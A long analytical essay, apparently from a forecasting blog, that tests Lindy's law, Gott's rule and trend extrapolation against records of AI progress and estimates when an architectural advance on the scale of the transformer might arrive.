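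The AI Impacts data fit an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. This counts against age-based reasoning, because under an exponential curve every conjecture would have the same 0.6% chance of being solved in the next year, however long it has been open. Gott's rule happens to give the same figure for the Riemann hypothesis, but it gives 3.2% for a 30-year-old conjecture, more than five times as much.

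The curve may be misleading, though. Bergal suspects that people are more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it. If so, the data would be missing old unsolved problems, which are the cases that would show a Lindy effect. Hard conjectures may also be more famous, and there is little data on the longest waits.

### What 2026 did to the rate

Both the half-life and Gott's rule assume that problems are solved at a steady rate, even if nobody knows what it is. The website erdosproblems.com, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom started in 2023, provides data for testing that assumption. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved in 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, or about 67 a year. That is roughly 10% a year of the approximately 700 problems marked open in early 2026.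 The true rate of discovery was lower, since some of the changes recorded proofs from years earlier.

In August 2026 Epoch AI (2026) fixed a list of 68 open Erdős problems. By 29 October, people or AI had solved 17 of them. Erdős died in 1996, so the problems were at least about 30 years old, and under Gott's rule the expected number of solutions in three months was at most 0.6. Under a half-life of 117 years, it was 0.1. If the new pace continued, half of the remaining problems would be solved in about seven months, and the rate would be more than ten times the one on Bloom's site before AI became useful. The pace may not continue, because the easiest problems on a list are usually solved first.

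The 17 solutions should not count as 17 independent failures of Gott's rule, because most of the surprise comes from AI becoming much better at mathematics, which affected every problem on the list at once. An age-based forecast can't account for this improvement. It is based on how long a conjecture has already stayed open, and mathematicians didn't have 2026 models during those decades.

The results are less dramatic when researchers report their failures. Quanta Magazine describes a Google DeepMind team that ran its system on 700 problems in early 2026, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team solved nine of 353, for a few hundred dollars per problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* gave five AIs a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the others solved none. Much of the progress on Epoch AI's list therefore came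 from people, larger budgets, better methods or stronger models.

Experts did not foresee the change either. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. At a constant rate, that is about 6% a year. A crude base rate would have given a similar answer. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven such problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by November 2025. From that record, the version of Laplace's rule that counts every landmark gives a 3.8% chance of another solution within a year. AI solved one of the problems in September 2026 and the Riemann hypothesis two months later.

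### Forecasts that extended a trend

Measured performance provides many more outcomes to score. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 people for forecasts on subjects from AI to climate. Some were experts and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 questions to resolve. Individual participants did not beat a simple program that extended the current trend, or one that predicted no change. The median forecast was much better than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend program. Many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened, which suits simple programs.

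Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, ran a larger test on 1,731 speedrunning world records in 25 categories. Speedrunners compete to finish video games as fast as possible, and their records form long, well-dated series. Erdil and Sevilla found that improvements shrink roughly as a power of the number of records so far. After fitting this pattern to the first ten records in each category, they predicted the size of each later improvement with an average error of 0.59%, compared with 0.77% for a forecast of no improvement.

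Erdil and Sevilla then applied a similar model to 1,552 record results on 435 machine-learning benchmarks, and it again beat a forecast of no change. The data end in November 2021, before most of the progress that people now want to forecast. They also mention that some speedrunning series suddenly switched from slow to fast progress, but there were too few of these breaks to model.

Most of their work concerns the size of the next improvement rather than its date. To predict dates, they fitted a line to the logarithms of the gaps between records, much as Ruth does with landmarks. They extended the line if the gaps were getting longer, but drew at random from past gaps if they were getting shorter, because they didn't believe that waits could keep shrinking exponentially. Combined with the size model, this cut the average error of forecasts eight weeks ahead from 3.99% to 3.17%, on a measure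 that gives more weight to large misses. Ruth's method would have been better with the same rule.

For AI itself, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people's forecasts for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also close on a test of machine-learning research, where they predicted 1.1 and the result was 1.13. On a test of cybersecurity skills, they predicted 62% and AI reached 82%. Epoch AI suggests that one reason for this miss was that some respondents didn't extend the existing trend and simply said that the test looked hard.

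Many respondents seem to have forecast revenue by extending a trend, assuming that the sales of leading AI companies would keep growing two- or threefold a year. Sales actually grew about 4.8-fold. The median forecast was $16 billion in annualised revenue and the result was $30.4 billion, though an outdated starting figure in the survey made the error larger.

In January 2026, the forecaAjeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best AI time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. The best time horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 by the end of the year, but Cotra went higher because recent progress looked faster. By early March, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, the forecast seemed far too low. *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post on Cotra's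 blog Planned Obsolescence, replaced it with a guess of more than 100 hours.

METR's figure for the best public models in November was 27 hours. With less than a month of the year left, the original forecast was very close, and the revision was too high by a factor of almost four. The comparison is not exact, because METR had switched to new, harder tasks, and models might have scored higher on the kind Cotra had in mind. Still, the longer trend was the better one to extend here, since a year at the 89-day doubling time that METR estimated in January would have turned five hours into 86.

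### Forecasts that departed from one

Early AI researchers had no measurements to extend and relied on judgement. Muehlhauser (2016) collected their predictions. In 1957 Herbert Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but a computer did not beat the champion in a match until 1997. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would begin to improve themselves explosively in 1978, and by 1970 had moved the date to about 1994. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 27% expected AI with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% expected it to take more than 50. Muehlhauser warns that later writers exaggerated some of the hype.

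Recent judgement, by contrast, has mostly underestimated AI progress. On the four AI questions in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%; AI did so in July 2025.

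*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies together passed $100 billion in July. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, a reasonable forecast was six to 18 months.

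Todd's own forecasts were more aggressive than most but still often too low. Todd forecast a best FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but AI had passed that by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Todd gives two reasons for such misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last, so many of the forecasts assumed a pace between the old one and the new one. Todd had also read benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. Early on, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a score can seem stuck near zero shortly before it starts rising quickly.

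This seems to contradict Cotra's experience, where the older trend came closer. Both forecasters had to judge whether a recent acceleration would last, and the better answer depended on the metric. Todd's misses are less independent than they look, because most of the questions resolved during a single period of fast progress. Not all of Todd's forecasts were too slow. Todd correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far, and may have overestimated 2026 AI revenue with a median of $225 billion.

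Other forecasters expected faster progress than the trend implied, and their forecasts were too early. AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI speeding up its own development until it became superintelligent. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers with events and found that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that estimate to 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. At those speeds, a year of the scenario takes 16 to 18 months. They helped write AI 2027, so they were grading their own work, but by their estimates the scenario was much closer to events than the sigmoid forecast whose ceiling AI had already passed.

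Cotra also made ten forecasts about specific tasks, with no trend to extend. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of five tasks by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each of the other five. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores the forecasts as of 13 August. In the 80% group, AI had beaten a Pokémon game, solved the hardest problem at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and probably produced a passable visual novel. The other two tasks, a birthday party and a four-minute film, remained uncertain. In the 20% group, AI had arguably done the mathematics for a publishable paper, but it was nowhere near organising a wedding.

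Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted. But if the probabilities were well calibrated, there would be about four successes from the first group and one from the second by the end of December. By August there had been three from the first and perhaps one from the second. The probabilities may turn out to be about right, even though mathematics moved much faster than Cotra expected and party planning did not.

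## A worked forecast of the next advance on the scale of the transformer

Many people who doubt that language models can become AGI conclude that AGI is too far off to worry about. Scott Alexander disputed that conclusion in May 2026 in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the post that contains Ruth's list. He granted for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, and asked how long one would take to arrive. His reasoning in Astral Codex Ten goes like this:

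1. The missing paradigm is probably no larger than deep learning. The human brain is a neural network, so AGI will very likely use neural networks too, and deep learning seems a reasonable way to reproduce the brain's learning on a computer.
2. The transformer was nine years old and deep learning sixteen. Lindy's law makes those ages the median waits for another advance of each size.
3. The same law gives a 25% chance of an advance like the transformer within three years, and of one like deep learning within about five.
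4. AI companies already have enough computers to scale up a new design quickly, so little time would pass between its invention and its full effect.
5. AGI could therefore arrive in the late 2020s or early 2030s even if it needs a new paradigm.

Counting from May 2026, Lindy's law gives a 29% chance of a successor to the transformer by the end of 2029 and a 43% chance by the end of 2032. These chances are too high to ignore, but they also support the sceptic's view that a successor will probably arrive after 2032.

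Alexander adds that three to five years is roughly the timeline of people who expect language models to reach AGI unaided. This compares his 25th percentile with something closer to their median. Ord's *Broad Timelines* reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo gives it a 27% chance by 2028 and has a median of 2030. His 25% point is about two years away and Alexander's about three, but their medians are four and nine years away.

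### The estimates side by side

The table gives the wait in years from December 2026 under each method. The first four rows cover any advance that Alexander would list, including another like test-time reasoning. The last five cover only an advance on the scale of the transformer.

| Method | Size of advance | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age alone | Any landmark | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 2028 |
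| All gaps since 1958 | Any landmark | 4.1 | 10.2 | 22.0 | 2037 |
| Gaps since 2010 | Any landmark | 1.7 | 4.4 | 9.9 | 2031 |
| Power-law process | Any landmark | 2.0 | 4.8 | 9.3 | 2031 |
| Age alone | Transformer-sized | 3.2 | 9.5 | 28.5 | 2036 |
| All gaps since 1958 | Transformer-sized | 6.9 | 17.9 | 40.5 | 2044 |
| Gaps since 2010 | Transformer-sized | 2.6 | 7.0 | 16.9 | 2033 |
| Power-law process | Transformer-sized | 5.4 | 12.9 | 25.3 | 2039 |
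| Age in research effort | Transformer-sized | 1.3 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 2030 |

The effort row assumes that research effort grows 20% a year and that each unit of effort stays equally productive. The row for gaps between transformer-sized advances since 2010 includes the notional extra event because only one such gap is complete.

Ruth's early dates all come from the upper half of the table. They don't help someone who thinks AGI needs another advance as big as the transformer, since an advance only as big as test-time reasoning could arrive in 2028 and not meet that requirement.

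Peter doesn't have a good reason to prefer one of the lower five rows, so he could give them equal weight and average their probabilities. The result is a 25% chance of a successor within three years, 36% within five and 55% within ten. The median wait is eight and a half years, which ends in 2035, and the 75th percentile is 22 years. This is very close to Alexander's forecast, but it isn't independent support for it, because all five rows use the same three or four dates. The forecast also depends on the weights, and dropping the effort row, which relies on the most doubtful assumptions, raises the median to about 11 years.

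### Whether Lindy's law is an upper bound

Alexander expects progress to be faster than Lindy's law predicts, and calls the law "a useful upper bound". He presumably means that the true odds favour earlier dates, since the law sets no limit on the wait itself and gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 28 years. But two of the other four forecasts for a transformer-sized advance have later medians than the law does, because they include the 43 years before deep learning.

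He starts from the idea that gaps between advances stay about the same length as a field grows, because more researchers make up for ideas getting harder to find. He then argues that the gaps should shrink in AI, because AI research has grown at an unprecedented pace and will grow even faster once AI does more of it.

The transformer-sized list provides little evidence about the first claim because it has only two completed gaps, of 43 and 7 years. Under a constant rate, two gaps would be at least that unequal about 28% of the time, so the record is compatible with a constant rate and with many other patterns.

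The present gap counts against the second claim. It has already lasted longer than the seven years between deep learning and the transformer, although far more people have been working on AI. If fast growth shortened the gaps, this one should have been short. A fast-growing field may also use up its easy ideas faster, in which case the two effects cancel out and Peter's estimate returns to nine and a half years. Automated research could still change this, but on the evidence so far Lindy's law looks more like a middle estimate than an upper bound.

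### How many paradigms, and which ones

Alexander's argument also depends on AGI needing only one new paradigm. People who believe this often argue that a model would surely be AGI if it improved on today's models as much as they improve on models from before 2017. That is plausible, but nobody can check it in advance. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs.

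The difference between one and two is large. Suppose transformer-sized advances arrive at a constant but unknown rate, as in the derivation of Gott's rule, and AGI needs k of them. If a is the time since the last one, the chance that at least k arrive within t years is

(t / (a + t))^k

With k equal to 1, this is Gott's rule. With k equal to 2, Alexander's 25% chance within three years falls to about 6%, and the median wait rises from 9.5 years to 23.

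Lindy's law estimates when an advance as important as the transformer will appear, but a sceptic is usually waiting for a specific advance, and the next one may not be it. If only a fraction q of transformer-sized advances would supply what AGI lacks, the median wait becomes a/q, which is 19 years when q is one half.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, replied to Alexander in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022). He put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, compared with Alexander's 60%, and the chance that AGI will need to manipulate symbols, as traditional software does, at 80%, compared with Alexander's 34%. But a new network that trained ten times as efficiently could be as large an advance as the transformer and still lack the symbol manipulation he thinks is missing.

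However, the shift Marcus wants may not need an invention as big as the transformer. He said he would count a system as such a shift if a language model were only one component, alongside others such as a memory for symbolic propositions that it could read and write. Developers have since built agents that keep notes, search databases and run ordinary programs. These may fall short of what he had in mind, but they show that how people assemble AI systems can change without a new kind of network.

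### From invention to use

Alexander expects a new design to spread faster than the transformer did, because the data centres already exist. If a promising design appeared in 2030, companies could give it enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

Test-time reasoning is a partial check on this. Researchers showed in January 2022 that writing out intermediate steps helps large models. OpenAI released its first model trained to reason in September 2024, more than two and a half years later, even though companies had far more compute than in 2017. Developers still had to work out how to train models to reason well.

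Suppose the next paradigm needs two years of such work. It would then have to be invented within one year to be in use within three, and Gott's rule puts the chance of that at 9.5% instead of 24%. But the delay could also help Alexander's case. Few people in late 2017 would have recognised the transformer as a landmark, and a paper from 2025 or 2026 could already describe its successor. In that case, some of the two years has already passed.

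### What people in the field expect

Few experts give a date for the next paradigm itself. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave one at Davos in January 2025, predicting a new paradigm for AI architectures within three to five years. That means between 2028 and 2030, which is possible but unlikely under Peter's averaged forecast. LeCun has often said that language models won't lead to human-level AI, yet he expects their replacement soon. This supports Alexander's point that someone can believe a new paradigm is needed without expecting a long wait for it.

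Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that AI able to learn as well as a person was five to 20 years away. He was forecasting an ability, but he thought reaching it would take new research rather than just more scaling. His range, from 2030 to 2045, is similar to the middle half of Peter's averaged forecast, which runs from late 2029 to 2048.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told students he would bet that another architecture will bring as big a gain as transformers did over LSTMs. Dubach, in *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*, thinks Altman is probably right, because researchers have proved that some of the transformer's worst properties are mathematical limits that better data and more compute can't remove. For example, the computation required for standard attention grows with the square of the text's length. But proving that transformers have these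 limits doesn't show that a better architecture is close.

Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years. Gott's rule gives a similarly wide 80% interval for the transformer's successor, from one year to 86. Ord argues that informed people disagree too much for anyone to justify a narrow range, and that a single number misleads listeners. If Peter tells people "nine years", most will hear something like "between eight and ten", but his forecast puts only about a 5% chance on that range.

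### The Rush–Frankle bet

Sasha Rush, of Cornell Tech and the AI company Hugging Face, and Jonathan Frankle, who was then at Harvard, made a public bet on how long the transformer would remain the leading architecture. Their bet is almost a direct test of Peter's method. Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still holds the state of the art on most benchmarked language tasks on 1 January 2027, according to the terms on *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold.

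Rush created the bet's web page, *transformers-bet* (srush, 2022), in March 2022. The transformer was then 4.7 years old and the bet had 4.8 years to run, so Gott's rule gave a 51% chance that a successor would arrive in time. The bet was almost even if a successor had only to exist. Using every gap on Peter's list since 1958 would have put the chance at about 20%. Both figures overstate Rush's chance of winning, because a new design also needed time to take over the benchmarks.

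With less than four weeks left in the bet, Rush has almost certainly lost. In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is ‘Attention’ the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) still described attention, the transformer's central operation, as "undergirding the current AI revolution". As of November 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) gave transformers a 98% chance of still leading, on a question about the same deadline. The Manifold market was at only 64% in April 2026, perhaps because traders weren't sure what counts as "Transformer-like".

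The outcome favours the longer forecast over Gott's rule, but only slightly, because it is one event and the bet isn't quite about invention. In an October 2022 interview, *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2022), Rush already expected to lose and called it as much a bet on the sociology of science as on language processing. Rush explained that developers of very large models have to plan years ahead and buy their computers in advance, so they avoid major changes even if a better design exists, and that chip makers then build hardware that suits transformers, which makes alternatives harder to try.

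The bet's wording also obscures a more gradual change. Rush made the bet partly because of S4, a model that does not use attention and instead carries a compressed memory forward as it reads. He hoped that someone like Albert Gu, one of S4's inventors, could invent something radically new on a small budget. Since then, researchers have combined the two approaches. *Kimi Linear* (Du, 2025) describes a hybrid that mixes layers of standard attention with layers that use a form of attention needing less computation. With identical training, the hybrid beat a full-attention model on every task tested. It also needed up to 75% less memory for earlier text and produced text up to six times as fast with very long inputs.

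Gu is still working on the problem. *Not Every Token Deserves Softmax* (Gu, 2026) introduces a design in which a learned router keeps some tokens (words or parts of words) in full for standard attention and compresses the rest into a memory of fixed size. Models with this design and 400 million to 2 billion parameters performed about as well as transformers while storing about 90% less.

Neither design would clearly pass Peter's threshold of a tenfold compute-equivalent gain. Their reported advantages are mostly in memory and speed when the model is running, and Gu's models are small. But if developers keep replacing parts of the transformer, they could end up with something quite different without any single paper that Peter could use to date the end of his open gap.

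### Whether inventions arrive on demand

Alexander also thinks new paradigms become useful when an old one can no longer turn more scale into better results, and that companies have little reason to risk switching before then. If scaling stalled, he expects they would spend a few confused months trying existing proposals, find one that works, and continue "from wherever it left off". If he is right, all these dates matter less, and Ruth can extend the capability trend without asking when the next invention will come.

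A forecast of a few months is a strong claim. At the hazard rate that Lindy's law implies today, about 0.105 a year, the median wait would be 6.6 years. A median of six months requires a rate of 1.4 a year, 13 times as high, and a median of three months requires a rate 26 times as high. Increases that large are conceivable. If companies now spend 4% of their research effort on alternatives, they could multiply that effort by 25 by switching everything over. But the rate of discovery would rise in proportion only if effort is the limit, and more spending doesn't guarantee new ideas.

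Alexander also seems to understate how much companies are doing now. *Transformer奠基人Noam Shazeer离开Google加入OpenAI，担任架构研究负责人* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, reports that Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, left Google in June 2026 to lead architecture research at OpenAI. Google had brought him back less than two years earlier in a deal for technology and staff worth about $2.7 billion. Companies that compete this hard for an architecture researcher probably intend to change the architecture.

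This makes it more likely that a replacement will be ready when scaling stalls. But a stall would also increase the search by less, because some of it is already under way. And if OpenAI has tested the obvious alternatives and kept the transformer, the other proposals it has may not be very good. The hybrids are more encouraging for Alexander's view because they are working designs that companies could scale up, though they mainly make models cheaper to run.

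The historical evidence is mixed. Reasoning models fit his account well, because they began to improve quickly at about the time when, according to Ge and colleagues' fitted curves, gains from bigger models and more data were slowing. The 43 years between the multi-layer perceptron and deep learning do not fit it well, because researchers wanted better neural networks for much of that time but lacked the computers and data to show what the networks could do. Today's companies have plenty of both, so a shortage is less likely to hold them up.

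Even if a new paradigm arrives promptly, progress may not continue at the old rate. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of compute. Because the new approach changed the slope in both cases, extending the old trend would have correctly predicted continued progress but misjudged its speed.

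### An ability the trend doesn't measure

A missing ability could also hold AGI back without causing a stall. Suppose benchmark scores keep rising, but AI still can't do something that benchmarks barely test. Companies would see scaling work and have no reason to hurry the search for a new paradigm, so Alexander's mechanism would never start.

The most likely candidate is learning on the job. Developers normally freeze a model after training, so it can consult notes about yesterday's work but does not learn from it as an employee would. Huxiu cites a Google DeepMind paper which argues that transformers are poor at maintaining an internal state that keeps changing, and compares their long inputs to looking through old notes. Ord quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's median forecast of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. If this needs an invention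 on the scale of the transformer and Lindy's law applies, the median is 2036, and there is a 25% chance that it takes until 2055 or later.

Predictions that AI will stay stuck because it lacks some ability do not have a good record. In 2022 Marcus argued that the failures of large models were a reason to look at alternatives, and gave a less than 20% chance that scaling the existing kinds of network would be enough for AGI. He may still be right about AGI, but models descended from the ones he criticised have since solved famous open problems in mathematics.

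A long delay is also hard to reconcile with the trend continuing. METR's time horizon for the best public models is 27 hours. Even if it doubled only every seven months, it would reach about 2 million hours by mid-2036, or roughly a thousand years of one person's work. It is hard to imagine a project of that size that requires no learning along the way. AI that could complete such projects half the time would either have the missing ability, have found a way to do without it, or be able to help researchers invent it.

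So if the ability is essential, the horizons should eventually flatten without it. Companies would then have the reason to search that Alexander describes, and the delay would depend on how long the search took. It might take months if good candidates are already available. If nobody has the right idea yet, Peter's five estimates for a transformer-sized advance apply, and three of them have medians of more than nine years.
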